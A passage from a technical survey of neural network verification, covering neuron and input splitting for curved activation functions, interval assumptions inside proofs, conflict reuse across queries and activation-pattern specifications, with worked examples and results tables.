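| Network | No splitting | Cut in the middle, BaBSR score | Cut in the middle, BBPS score | Cut from the table, BBPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| All twelve networks | 271 | 361 | 531 | 558 |

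Splitting doubled the number of proofs, and most of the gain came from choosing the right neuron. Across all twelve networks, the better score for choosing neurons added 170 proofs, and the better cutting points added 27. The cutting point hardly mattered for sigmoid and tanh, which fits the small differences in area for tanh above, but it mattered more for GELU.

The benefit of splitting shrinks as networks grow. For GELU, splitting added 38 proofs on the 4×100 network but 12 on the 4×500 network. Larger input changes also reduce the benefit. At 8/255, splitting raised the number of proofs from 34 to 35 on the GELU network, though it raised it from 2 to 22 on the sine network. Network size isn't the only factor, however. On a GELU network with six convolutional and fully connected layers and shortcut connections between them, splitting raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74.

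The method helped less on eight older sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, and on two of them it didn't help at all. On the sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 100 properties both with and without splitting, although attacks had disproved only 8. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds on this network were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the network wasn't trained for robustness. If the intervals in the later layers are very wide, narrowing one of them changes little, and GenBaB doesn't recompute the others after a split.

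The table compares this verifier with the earlier ones by the number of properties each proved on three of the sigmoid digit networks.

| Method | 6×100 | 6×200 | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 65 | 81 | not run |
| Marabou with refinement (Wu and colleagues) | 65 | 75 | 63 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 62 | 81 | 84 |
| GenBaB | 71 | 83 | 92 |
| Not ruled out by attacks | 93 | 99 | 97 |

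On the 6×200 network, α,β-CROWN proved as many properties without any splitting as VeriNet did with it. Much of the progress since 2020 therefore comes from better bounds, which help whether or not the verifier splits. (The table leaves out the 9×100 network because Marabou's published score there is doubtful.)

### Networks that mix ReLU with curves

GenBaB's most striking results are on small vision transformers, where splitting raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49 on one model and from 3 to 72 on another. But these transformers contain ReLU neurons as well as products, divisions, square roots and exponentials. To find out which splits were responsible, Shi and colleagues reran the search, splitting only the ReLUs. In the model names below, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the number of attention heads.

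| Model | No splitting | Only ReLUs split | Everything split | Not ruled out by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-1-3 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| ViT-1-6 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| ViT-2-3 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| ViT-2-6 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power-grid planning | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

Ordinary on/off splitting accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and splitting the curved operations adds one or two proofs per model. For the power-grid network, the extra proof brought the total to 22 of the benchmark's 23 properties, and an attack had already refuted the remaining one.

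These results therefore don't show that interval splitting works well on transformers in general. Most transformers use GELU or a gated function where these models have ReLU, so a verifier would have no on/off splits. The GELU results above are encouraging, but they come from networks without attention. Results on LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, improved only a little, with the counts on three of them rising from 82 to 84, from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14.

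Zhou and colleagues' method for shrinking the input box after a split works for any activation function and any cutting point, not just for ReLU phases. On the competition's vision transformer benchmark, it raised the share of proved properties from 59% to 61% and cut the average time per proof from 22 seconds to 11.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting the intervals of individual neurons. This needs no on/off point and no special treatment of curves. A smaller box narrows the intervals of all neurons that depend on the divided input, in every layer, and the verifier redraws the lines to fit the narrower intervals.

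In the ReLU version of the example, the property is y ≤ 2.5, but the linear bound for the whole square is 3. Halving the range of x₁ lowers the bound to 1.33 on the left half, which proves the property there, and to 2.67 on the right half. Halving the range of x₂ in the right half then lowers the bound to 2.5 on both quarters. The proof takes three boxes, the same number as with phase splitting.

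The main limit on input splitting is the number of inputs, so it works best for networks with few of them, such as controllers and the collision-avoidance networks. Halving every pixel's range once in a 28 by 28 picture would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and halving the range of just a few pixels hardly affects the output. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* gives this "curse of dimensionality" as its reason for splitting neurons instead.

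Even there the number of boxes can be huge. For one set of controller benchmarks, α,β-CROWN needed 142 million subproblems. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 5.3 million by reusing linear bounds that the verifier had already computed. When a linear bound fails to prove the property for a whole box, it often still proves it for part of the box, and the verifier can cut that part away. In the example, the linear bound for the whole square is y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. Recomputing the bound on the remaining strip, where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, gives y ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without any splitting.

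The saving in time was smaller, from 115 seconds to 84, because each subproblem takes more work. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, the most thorough version of the method halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long. The method's value is clearest on the hardest problems. With the method, one stability proof for a quadrotor controller took 29 hours and 1.5 billion subproblems, while α,β-CROWN without it had not finished after three days.

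For ReLU networks, input splitting also removes the guarantee that the search ends. The example network satisfies y ≤ 2 exactly, and phase splitting proves it in three cases. Splitting the input into boxes cannot prove it, because any box at the corner (1, 1), however small, contains points with x₁ > x₂ and points with x₁ < x₂. The second neuron therefore remains unstable, and the bound stays slightly above 2. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows the same failure in a network that computes the larger of two inputs.

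Hjort and Rezine cut the input space along the slanted line where an unstable neuron's linear formula equals zero, then rotate the coordinates so that ordinary bound propagation still works on the pieces. For the network that computes a maximum, one cut along the diagonal is enough. On the collision-avoidance networks, their method needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, a verifier that divides one input at a time.

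Their method is for ReLU networks. A verifier could cut along z = p for a tanh neuron in the same way, but the neuron would still be curved on both sides. With curved activations, neither splitting neurons nor splitting inputs guarantees an answer, so input splitting is at less of a disadvantage than in ReLU networks. The choice between them then depends mostly on the number of inputs and on how much each cut tightens the bounds.

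## Interval bounds as assumptions inside a proof

Case splitting adds constraints to neurons, but the proof still covers the whole input set because the branches together do. A verifier can also add a constraint and never check the other branch. This saves a lot of work, but the proof covers only the inputs that satisfy the constraint, so the conclusion must state it.

### Derived bounds and imposed assumptions

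A derived bound is an interval bound that the verifier has proved for the whole input set. In the example network, z₁ lies in [−2, 2] for every input in the square, so using this bound excludes no inputs. An imposed assumption is a constraint that the verifier adds without proving it, such as "z₁ and z₂ both lie in [0, 1]". The inputs that satisfy this constraint form a tilted square with corners (0, 0), (½, ½), (1, 0) and (½, −½), which covers an eighth of the input set.

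A verifier may store proven bounds and assumed bounds in the same way, as two numbers attached to a neuron, and confusing them can turn a correct calculation into a false claim. In the tanh version of the example, if z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 1], both neurons output at least 0, so the property y ≥ 0 holds for every input that satisfies this assumption. It does not hold for all inputs, because at (−1, 0) both pre-activations are −1 and y is −1.523.

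Whether a bound counts as derived depends on the input set. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use bounds for two different input sets. They explain a classification by finding input features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. Their method starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time.

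Their illustration has the same two ReLU neurons as the example network, with x₁ in [0, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.5]. Over this whole box, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.2. To test whether x₁ can vary freely, the method fixes x₂ at 0.2, which lowers the bound to 0.9. The bound of 0.9 is correct for this query and makes the query easier to solve. Afterwards, the method restores the bound of 1.2.

If the solver kept 0.9 for the next query, which holds x₁ at 0.7 and lets x₂ vary, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.9 would exclude every x₂ above 0.2. The solver would check only one input but report a result for the whole range. Restoring the bounds each time makes the method safe, and it is often much faster than the original. On a digit-recognition network with six layers of 12 neurons, it cut the total time from 3,505 seconds to 376, though it was slower on several smaller networks.

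### Fixing phases at a sample input

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf et al., 2026) also imposes assumptions on hidden neurons. It also aims to explain why a network assigns a sample input to some class c. The explanation is a formula that the sample satisfies, and the network must assign class c to every input that satisfies it. Such a formula can relate features to one another, as in x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, instead of only fixing some of them.

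The method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula combining logic and arithmetic has a solution. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the sample and notes the phase of each neuron it wants to fix.
2. It replaces each of these neurons by the formula for that phase, z or 0. This gives a restricted network with fewer cases.
3. It records the matching constraints, z > 0 or z ≤ 0, in a separate formula φ_C.
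4. The solver proves that the restricted network assigns the sample to class c. From this proof the method extracts a more general condition φ′ that still guarantees class c in the restricted network. One way to do this is Craig interpolation, which replaces "the input equals the sample" by a weaker condition that is still enough for the proof.
5. The final explanation is "φ′ and φ_C".

Their Theorem 1 states that this explanation is correct for the original network. To prove it, they first note that the sample satisfies both φ′ and φ_C, so some input satisfies the explanation. They then show that no input satisfying the explanation can get a different class. On inputs that satisfy φ_C, every fixed neuron is in its assumed phase, so the original and restricted networks compute the same values. An input that satisfied the explanation but got a different class would therefore get that class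 in the restricted network too, which φ′ rules out.

Every run of the original network that satisfies φ_C is also a run of the restricted network. The converse is false because the restricted formula "output = z" also allows negative z. The printed proof includes the incorrect claim that the original encoding together with φ_C is equivalent to the restricted encoding, but the argument uses only the true direction, as does the interval version below.

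A small network from the same paper shows why φ_C has to stay in the conclusion. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two ReLU neurons with pre-activations 2x₁ + x₃ and −x₁ + x₂ − x₃. The score for class 1 is a₁ − 4a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the neurons' outputs, and the score for class 2 is its negative. At the sample (1, 1, 3), the pre-activations are 5 and −3, so the first neuron is active and the second is inactive.

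Fixing both phases turns the score for class 1 into 2x₁ + x₃, which is never negative on the input box. The restricted network therefore assigns every input to class 1, and φ′ can be a condition that is always true. Without φ_C, the result would be "every input belongs to class 1", which is false because the real network puts (0, 4, 0) in class 2, with scores of −16 and 16. With φ_C, the explanation is that the class is 1 whenever 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, which is correct. It misses some class 1 inputs, such as (1, 2.2, 1), whose second neuron is active.

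### Four ways to use the sample's phases

A solver can also use the sample's phases as hints. Kolárik and colleagues call this guiding: the solver tries the suggested phase first but still has to deal with the other one. A guided neuron adds no assumption to the conclusion. They compare four configurations:

- *Direct* neither fixes nor guides any neuron.
- *Guide-all* guides every neuron and fixes none.
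- *Fix-all* fixes every neuron.
- *Hybrid* fixes every neuron except those that change phase between the sample and a nearby input of another class, which a gradient search finds. It guides the rest.

One suggestion is to leave a neuron unfixed if its pre-activation at the sample is close to zero (within 0.001, say). Fixing it would put the sample at the very edge of the region the explanation covers.

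The experiments used networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons on three image datasets and up to eight layers on two medical ones. Each configuration was tested on 100 samples per dataset, with a limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. *Direct* finished only on shallow networks, while *Guide-all* also finished on deeper ones. *Guide-all* uses no assumptions, so part of the gain comes from the order in which the solver tries the cases alone.

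*Fix-all* was the strongest configuration on the medical data and on traffic signs, but it ran out of time on the deeper networks for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to the linear-arithmetic part of their solver, OpenSMT, which was slow on the heavily constrained problem. So removing all the cases doesn't guarantee a fast proof. *Hybrid* avoided this slowdown and was usually the fastest or second fastest.

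On networks that predict heart-attack risk, extra assumptions made explanations cover more inputs, although they would normally be expected to reduce coverage. The *Fix-all* explanation covered everything that the *Guide-all* explanation did in 100% of the comparisons, and everything that the *Hybrid* explanation did in 98%. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises more easily from a proof with few cases, and that this outweighs the loss from the added constraints. The evidence is limited to networks with 13 inputs and at most four layers, and to one interpolation algorithm. With algorithms that generalise more, the comparison often had no clear winner.

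### From phases to intervals

Kolárik and colleagues write that their framework extends to any activation function, because a solver can handle the pieces of a piecewise-linear function directly and enclose a curve between lines. Their implementation covers only ReLU, and they leave other functions, including leaky ReLU, to future work. They don't state a theorem for intervals, so the version below is a construction modelled on their Theorem 1.

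Choose some neurons and an interval [l, u] for each of them. The assumed region is the set of inputs for which all the chosen pre-activations lie in their intervals. Two things change compared with the ReLU method:

- The constraint l ≤ z ≤ u replaces z > 0 or z ≤ 0.
- A sound relaxation of σ on [l, u] replaces the exact formula z or 0. Any set of pairs (z, a) will do, provided it contains (z, σ(z)) for every z in the interval. An output interval and a pair of lines both qualify.

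The claim is that if every output the relaxed network can produce has the desired property, then so does the original network's output for every input in the assumed region.

To prove this, we run the original network on any input in the assumed region and record the value of every neuron. These values fit the relaxed network's weights and biases because the two networks share them. At each chosen neuron, z lies in [l, u] because the input is in the assumed region, so the relaxation contains the pair (z, σ(z)). The recorded values are therefore a possible run of the relaxed network, so by assumption the output has the property.

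The argument doesn't depend on the shape of σ. The ReLU method is a special case in which an active neuron has the interval [0, u], an inactive one has [l, 0], and the relaxation is the exact linear formula. If the proof also relies on a condition φ′ on the inputs, the conclusion includes φ′ along with the intervals. Bounds that the verifier computes for later neurons under the assumption hold only in the assumed region.

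The region must also contain at least one input, or the result applies to nothing. Suppose a verifier assumes that z₁ and z₂ both lie in [1.5, 2] in the ReLU version of the example. Interval arithmetic then proves that y is at least 3 under this assumption, although y never exceeds 2. The result holds only because no input satisfies the assumption, since z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. The verifier can prevent this by choosing intervals that contain the pre-activations of an actual sample.

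*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) gives a result of the same form for networks whose activation functions are polynomials in Bernstein form. This form describes a polynomial on a given interval by a list of coefficients, and the polynomial's values on that interval lie between the smallest and largest coefficients. For z² on [−1, 1], the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, which give the sound but loose bounds −1 and 1. On [0, 1], they are 0, 0 and 1, and the bounds are exact. When the interval shrinks, a short calculation gives the new coefficients.

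Albool and Shoukry define an activation pattern as a box of inputs together with an interval for each hidden neuron's pre-activation. The pattern's region consists of the inputs in the box whose pre-activations all lie in these intervals. They prove, layer by layer, that bounds computed with the pattern's intervals are valid throughout the region. If the bounds establish the property, they do so only for that region.

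This limited conclusion is enough for BernBRS, which is designed to find inputs in a box that lead to a desired output. Together, the proved regions form a set of inputs guaranteed to do so. Constraints on the first layer are linear in the inputs, but constraints on deeper layers can give a region a complicated shape. After proving a region, BernBRS therefore repeats the bound computation without the deeper constraints. If the proof still succeeds, the conclusion no longer depends on them.

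### One assumption, three activation functions

In the example, the assumption that z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 1] works with any of the activation functions. ReLU, tanh and GELU all increase on [0, 1], so each neuron's output lies between σ(0), which is 0 for all three, and σ(1). GELU's turning point, at about −0.75, is outside the interval. Adding the bounds on the two outputs gives the middle column of the table, and the last column gives the true range over the whole input square.

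| Activation function | Range of y if z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 1] | Range of y on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Tanh | 0 to 1.523 | −1.523 to 1.523 |
| GELU | 0 to 1.683 | −0.340 to 1.954 |

Within the assumed region these bounds are exact. The network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and reaches the upper bound at (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1. Every combination of values from the two intervals occurs here, unlike on the whole square, so treating the neurons separately loses no precision.

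The table also shows why a developer who tested the software only on the ReLU version would miss a reporting error. With ReLU, both bounds happen to hold on the whole square, so they are still true if the assumption is left out. With tanh, only the upper bound holds everywhere. With GELU, neither does, since y is 1.954 at (1, 1) and about −0.34 at (−0.75, 0).

### What "independent of activation type" means

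The constraint l ≤ z ≤ u and the proof rule have the same form for every activation function. The verifier still needs a sound relaxation for each function, and an operation with several inputs, such as a product, needs an interval for each input.

The numerical bounds can depend on the activation function. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation w = y − 1.6. Under the assumption on z₁ and z₂, w is at most 0.4 with ReLU, −0.077 with tanh and 0.083 with GELU. If the second-layer neuron is a ReLU, it is inactive throughout the region when the first layer uses tanh, but it may be active when the first layer uses GELU. Using the tanh bound in the GELU version would be unsound, because w is 0.083 at (1, 0) with GELU. Only bounds on the first-layer pre-activations carry over, since no activation function comes before them.

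An assumption imposed on a deeper neuron can be copied from one network to the other, but it then holds for a different set of inputs. For example, w ≤ 0 holds on the whole square with tanh, but excludes (1, 0) with ReLU or GELU.

The same caution applies when one network imitates another. Albool and Shoukry trained a network with Bernstein activations to reproduce the last block and the classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model that they used to label sentences as positive or negative. They replaced softmax with a Bernstein function. They let one word vary in each of 43 sentences, with 6,321 replacement words in total. BernBRS proved that the imitation keeps its label for 6,320 of these replacements. TinyBERT kept its label when they tested it on all 6,321, but they point out that their proofs cover only the imitation.

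### What an interval assumption gives up

When every ReLU phase is fixed, a linear program can decide exactly whether the property holds within the assumed region. Assuming an interval for a tanh neuron still leaves a gap between the two lines that bound it, so the proof can fail even if the property holds throughout the region.

The earlier network subtracts two identical neurons, so it always outputs 0. If we assume that its input lies in [0, 1], the upper bound on the output is exactly 0 with ReLU. With tanh, the tangent at ½ and the chord give an upper bound of 0.094, and the verifier has to split the interval further to get closer to 0.

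Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up explanations by merging neurons that behave alike on the inputs under consideration, such as sigmoid neurons whose outputs are all close to 1. Their method works for any activation function applied to one neuron at a time. The smaller network outputs intervals wide enough to contain the original outputs. The guarantee again holds in only one direction. If fixing some features guarantees the class in the smaller network, it also guarantees the class in the original. If it doesn't, the original remains undecided, and the method undoes some of the merging and tries again, returning to the full network if necessary.

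Curved functions such as tanh also lack a natural threshold. For a ReLU, the sample determines which phase to assume, but for tanh it gives only one value of z, and the verifier must choose both ends of an interval around it. The verifier can therefore leave room on both sides of the sample, whereas a ReLU neuron with a pre-activation near zero has almost no room on one side.

### Choosing the widths

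Widening the intervals covers more inputs but makes the proof harder, and the best balance depends on the property. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.2 in the tanh version. At the sample (½, 0), both pre-activations are ½ and y is 0.924. If each interval extends equally far in both directions, the widest intervals for which interval arithmetic can prove the property are about [0.307, 0.693], because tanh(0.693) is just under 0.6. The inputs that satisfy both bounds make up only 2% of the input square.

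But this proof doesn't depend on the lower ends, since tanh is smallest there. Lowering both to −2 leaves the upper bound on y unchanged and expands the region to 60% of the square. The verifier can also give the two neurons different intervals. If z₁ can be as high as 2, its neuron outputs at most 0.964, so the proof still holds as long as z₂ is at most 0.24.

| Assumption used to prove y ≤ 1.2 | Share of the input square |
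|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ in [0.307, 0.693] | 2% |
| z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 0.693] | 60% |
| z₁ in [−2, 2], z₂ in [−2, 0.24] | 61% |
| The previous two and the last one with z₁ and z₂ exchanged, as three separate proofs | 88% |
| All inputs for which the property is true | 93% |

Separate proofs can be combined by taking the union of their regions, but not by widening every interval at once. In the table, z₁ can be unrestricted if z₂ is at most 0.24, and z₂ can be unrestricted if z₁ is at most 0.24. If both are unrestricted, the property fails at (1, 0), where y is 1.523. *FAME* makes the same point about input features, where two features may each be irrelevant alone but change the class together. It therefore adds up the largest effects of all the freed features in one linear bound and checks the total. In the example, the corresponding check is whether the largest outputs of the two neurons add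 up to at most 1.2.

A verifier that starts with very wide intervals may be unable to prove anything. DeepPoly's upper line for tanh on [−2, 2] is so flat that it gives a bound of 1.72 at the sample, where the true output is 0.924. The verifier then cannot prove y ≤ 1.2, however much the inputs are restricted, unless it redraws the line for a narrower interval. *FAME* describes this failure for linear bounds computed over too large an input set, and shrinks the set step by step, recomputing the bounds each time.

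With thousands of neurons, the verifier also has to select which ones to restrict. BernBRS uses parallel lines for each neuron, so the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the output is exactly the sum, over all neurons, of the gap between the neuron's lines times the size of its coefficient in the output formula. Halving a neuron's interval reduces its gap to roughly a quarter, so the expected gain is about three quarters of the neuron's term in the sum. BernBRS ranks the neurons by this gain and considers those at the top that together account for 80% of the total.

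To set the widths, BernBRS runs random inputs from the region through the network and computes the mean and standard deviation of each pre-activation. It proposes an interval that extends four standard deviations on either side of the mean, and uses that interval only if it is less than half as wide as the neuron's current one. No proposed interval in the example network is that narrow. The standard deviation of z₁ is 0.82, so its proposed interval would be wider than [−2, 2].

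The rule works better with many inputs, because a pre-activation reaches its extremes only if every input is at its own extreme in the right direction. Albool and Shoukry calculate the effect for a neuron with random, normally distributed weights and inputs that vary independently over equal ranges. With 784 pixels, the central interval is about a tenth as wide as the full one, yet the pre-activation falls outside it for only about 0.006% of the input volume.

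A proof must still cover that small remainder, since it may contain the inputs that break the property. In the GELU version of the example, y is largest at two corners of the square. BernBRS therefore keeps the tails as separate cases. For each neuron, it creates one case below the central interval and one above it, with the previous neurons held in their central intervals. A final case holds all the neurons in their central intervals. Five neurons give 11 cases, whereas splitting each into three parts independently would give 243. Together the cases cover the original region, so the split adds no assumption. A verifier that examined only the central case would have to state the intervals as assumptions in its conclusion.

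Albool and Shoukry tested the method on image classifiers with Bernstein activations, using a property that was true for about half of each input box. For handwritten digits and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the proved regions contained 63% and 70% of the inputs with the property, by estimated volume, in networks with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 48% and 14% in networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons. A baseline that used CROWN's bounds and split only the inputs proved no region in 108 runs. However, Albool and Shoukry adapted that baseline to Bernstein networks themselves, and splitting inputs is a weak strategy for images, so the comparison is little evidence of how BernBRS would perform against a verifier that splits neurons.

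## Using assumptions after the proof: reuse, specifications and monitors

After a proof ends, a verifier can reuse a constraint on a neuron in the next proof, a developer can make the constraint part of the network's specification, and a monitor can check it on every input while the network runs. All three uses are simpler with on/off status than with intervals.

### Reusing conflicts between phases

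Users often run many similar queries on a verifier. For example, to find how far an image can change before the network labels it differently, a program tries one radius after another, and each radius is a new query about the same network. Most verifiers start every query from scratch, but Elsaleh and colleagues reuse the conflict clauses from earlier queries.

A conflict clause records that certain neuron constraints cannot all hold in a violation. For example, the property y ≤ 1.2 on the whole square is false for the ReLU version of the example network, since y is 2 at (1, 0). Before finding this counterexample, the verifier may examine the case in which both neurons are inactive. The output is then 0, so this case contains no violation. The verifier records the clause "z₁ is active or z₂ is active", which every violation must satisfy.

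The clause remains valid for any query that refines the first one, meaning a query on the same network whose input set and set of violating outputs are subsets of the first query's. If an input in the second query violated the property with both neurons inactive, it would also do so in the first query, but the verifier has already ruled that out.

If the next query shrinks the square so that x₁ and x₂ lie in [−½, ½], the verifier can skip the case where both neurons are inactive. When it sets the first neuron to inactive, it can immediately set the second to active. A SAT solver, a program for propositional logic, makes these inferences after each round of bound propagation.

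Reusing conflicts in the opposite direction, from a smaller region to a larger one, is unsound. On the smaller square y never exceeds 1, so every combination of phases is a conflict. If the verifier applied these conflicts to the whole square, it would have no cases left to check and would report the false property y ≤ 1.2 as proved. A search for the largest safe radius both raises and lowers the radius, so each query reuses conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger radius. Of these, only the queries that failed to prove safety are useful, because a proof for a larger radius already covers every smaller one.

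Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to the verifier Marabou and tested it on three tasks.

| Task | Average | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius of digit images | Time | 315.6 s | 233.5 s |
| Certificates for a spacecraft docking controller | Time | 84.1 s | 43.9 s |
| Small set of pixels that guarantees a traffic sign's label | Size of the set | 848.5 | 844.2 |

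With reuse, Marabou ran 1.35 times as fast on the first task and 1.92 times as fast on the second. On the third, reuse shrank the sets faster after the first 20 seconds, but the final sizes were nearly the same. The docking figures leave out 189 of 680 queries, which Marabou solved before it had any conflicts to reuse. The pixel figures cover only the 70 of 1,000 images that produced usable conflicts. The average gain over all queries would therefore be smaller.

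### Conflicts between intervals

Elsaleh and colleagues implemented their method for ReLU and expect it to extend to other piecewise-linear functions. Their refinement argument requires both queries to constrain the same neurons of the same network, but the constraints can take any form. The argument therefore also works for intervals, although using the conflicts becomes more complicated.

In the tanh version of the example, let the property again be y ≤ 1.2. Suppose the verifier examines the subproblem with z₁ in [−1, 0.5] and z₂ in [0, 0.9]. The output is at most tanh(0.5) + tanh(0.9), or about 1.18, so the subproblem contains no violation. The negation of l ≤ z ≤ u is "z < l or z > u", which turns the conflict into the clause

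z₁ < −1 or z₁ > 0.5 or z₂ < 0 or z₂ > 0.9.

Two phases give a clause with two alternatives, while two intervals give four. To apply the clause later, the verifier has to test whether the current intervals lie inside the recorded ones. The outcome depends on how they overlap:

- If z₁ is in [−0.2, 0.4] and z₂ in [0.1, 0.7], both intervals lie inside the recorded ones, and the verifier can discard the subproblem.
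- If z₁ is in [−0.2, 0.6] and z₂ in [0.1, 0.9], only the second interval lies inside. A violation would need z₁ > 0.5, so the verifier can narrow z₁ to [0.5, 0.6].
- If z₁ is in [−1.5, 0.6] and z₂ in [0.1, 0.9], a violation would need z₁ below −1 or above 0.5. These are two separate pieces, so the verifier must either split the subproblem or ignore the clause.
- If z₁ is in [−0.2, 0.6] and z₂ in [0.1, 1], neither interval lies inside, and the clause has no effect.

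Widening the recorded intervals makes a conflict more useful. Tanh is increasing, so the bound of 1.18 doesn't depend on the lower ends, −1 and 0. Without them, the clause is "z₁ > 0.5 or z₂ > 0.9", which applies to more subproblems, and excluding a neuron's interval never splits the rest of its range into two pieces. With ReLU, one can similarly drop phases that the refutation doesn't need. Elsaleh and colleagues leave this for future work because finding those phases takes extra computation.

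The number of possible thresholds is unlimited, so the SAT solver needs a variable for each new threshold and clauses that relate the variables, such as "z₁ ≤ 0.5 implies z₁ ≤ 0.9".

Two queries may also cut the same neuron at different points. On the whole square, z₂ lies in [−2, 2], so a verifier that cuts at the midpoint cuts at 0. It then refutes the branch z₂ ≤ 0, where y is at most 0.964. If the next query allows only x₁ ≥ 0, z₂ lies in [−1, 2] and the midpoint is 0.5. The recorded conflict z₂ ≤ 0 covers only part of the new branch z₂ ≤ 0.5, so the verifier can't discard the branch and can only raise its lower bound on z₂ from −1 to 0.

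A verifier could avoid this mismatch by cutting at the same fixed points in every query, such as multiples of ¼. These cuts would sometimes be worse, but the loss might be small, since the choice of cutting point made little difference for tanh in experiments by Shi and colleagues.

### When the network itself changes

Conflict clauses don't carry over to a different network, even one whose weights have only been slightly rounded, because a combination that was impossible before may now occur. Earlier work on reuse mostly dealt with modified networks. According to Elsaleh and colleagues, IVAN, a 2023 method by Ugare and others, resumes the search from the leaves of an earlier search tree. The old phase splits only guide the search, and the verifier still has to prove the property in every branch for the new network. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample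 Potentiality* (2025) also deals with modified networks.

Interval bounds from one proof can provide more than hints for another. FANC (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) transfers bounds from abstract interpretation to certify several approximate versions of one network.

In the example network, a bound on the pre-activations lets a verifier reuse part of a proof after the weights change. The proof that y ≤ 1.95 for the tanh version holds whenever both pre-activations lie in [−2.1, 2.1], because 2·tanh(2.1) is about 1.941. If rounding changes the first layer's weights from 1 to 1.03 and from −1 to −1.03, the pre-activations lie in [−2.06, 2.06], which is still inside that interval, so the verifier has to recompute only the first layer.

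With weights of 1.1, the range grows to [−2.2, 2.2] and the old proof no longer applies. The new interval bound on y is 1.951, just above the limit. This containment test works for any activation function, but if the later layers change too, the verifier has to check them again.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Robustness proofs cover small neighbourhoods around known images, and new images rarely fall inside them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) compared handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Even the two most similar images of a digit differed in some pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest change allowed in the 2021 competition. Proofs around all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images.

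Geng and colleagues use hidden neurons to describe a larger set of inputs. A neural activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. The goal is to prove that the network assigns every input following the pattern to a certain class. The pattern is an imposed assumption, but it doesn't depend on a single sample input.

To find the pattern for a digit, the method runs all training images of that digit through the network. It adds a neuron to the pattern as active if the neuron is active for at least a fraction δ of the images, and as inactive if it is inactive for at least that fraction. Lowering δ adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it. The table shows this for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images.

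| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every input following the pattern as a 1. The paper reports no such proof for the other digits. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1. The paper's summary gives 84% as the figure for the whole dataset, but across all ten digits 78% of the images follow their digit's pattern.

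A pattern can also restrict an ordinary robustness property. For seven digit images, attacks had found counterexamples within the competition's limits. Once the changed images also had to follow the pattern for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved robustness for all seven at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3. The counterexamples still exist, but the proved claim excludes them because they don't follow the pattern.

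A pattern found this way usually includes neurons that the proof doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove them in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. Their basic algorithm removes the constraint on one neuron at a time and reruns the verifier. If the proof fails, the algorithm restores that constraint. Faster versions remove the constraints on random groups of neurons, or use adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter.

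One example is the set of inputs for which a collision-avoidance network should advise a weak left turn. Neighbourhoods of three reference points cover 4% of this set, a pattern learned from the whole set covers 26%, and the reduced pattern covers 32%.

### Patterns made of intervals

Neither paper tests an activation function other than ReLU. In 2022, Geng and colleagues wrote that their approach could extend to other functions and proposed, as future work, dividing a neuron's values into three ranges, split at 0 and 1. The 2024 paper by Geng and colleagues defines a neuron's state as a range of output values, so its method would apply to any activation function whose outputs can be divided into such ranges.

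A pattern for GELU has to specify whether it restricts the pre-activation z or the output, because a narrow interval of outputs can correspond to two separate intervals for z. For example, the output is about −0.1 at both z = −0.25 and z = −1.5. The choice makes no difference for tanh, because tanh always increases.

Intervals can separate classes that on/off patterns can't. Geng and colleagues also require that no input follow the patterns of two classes, since the network cannot give it both labels. Two on/off patterns clearly meet this requirement if one needs a neuron to be active and the other needs it to be inactive. Two interval patterns meet it if one neuron has non-overlapping intervals, such as [0.2, 0.9] for one class and [1.1, 1.8] for the other. An on/off pattern would miss this difference because it would list the neuron as active for both classes.

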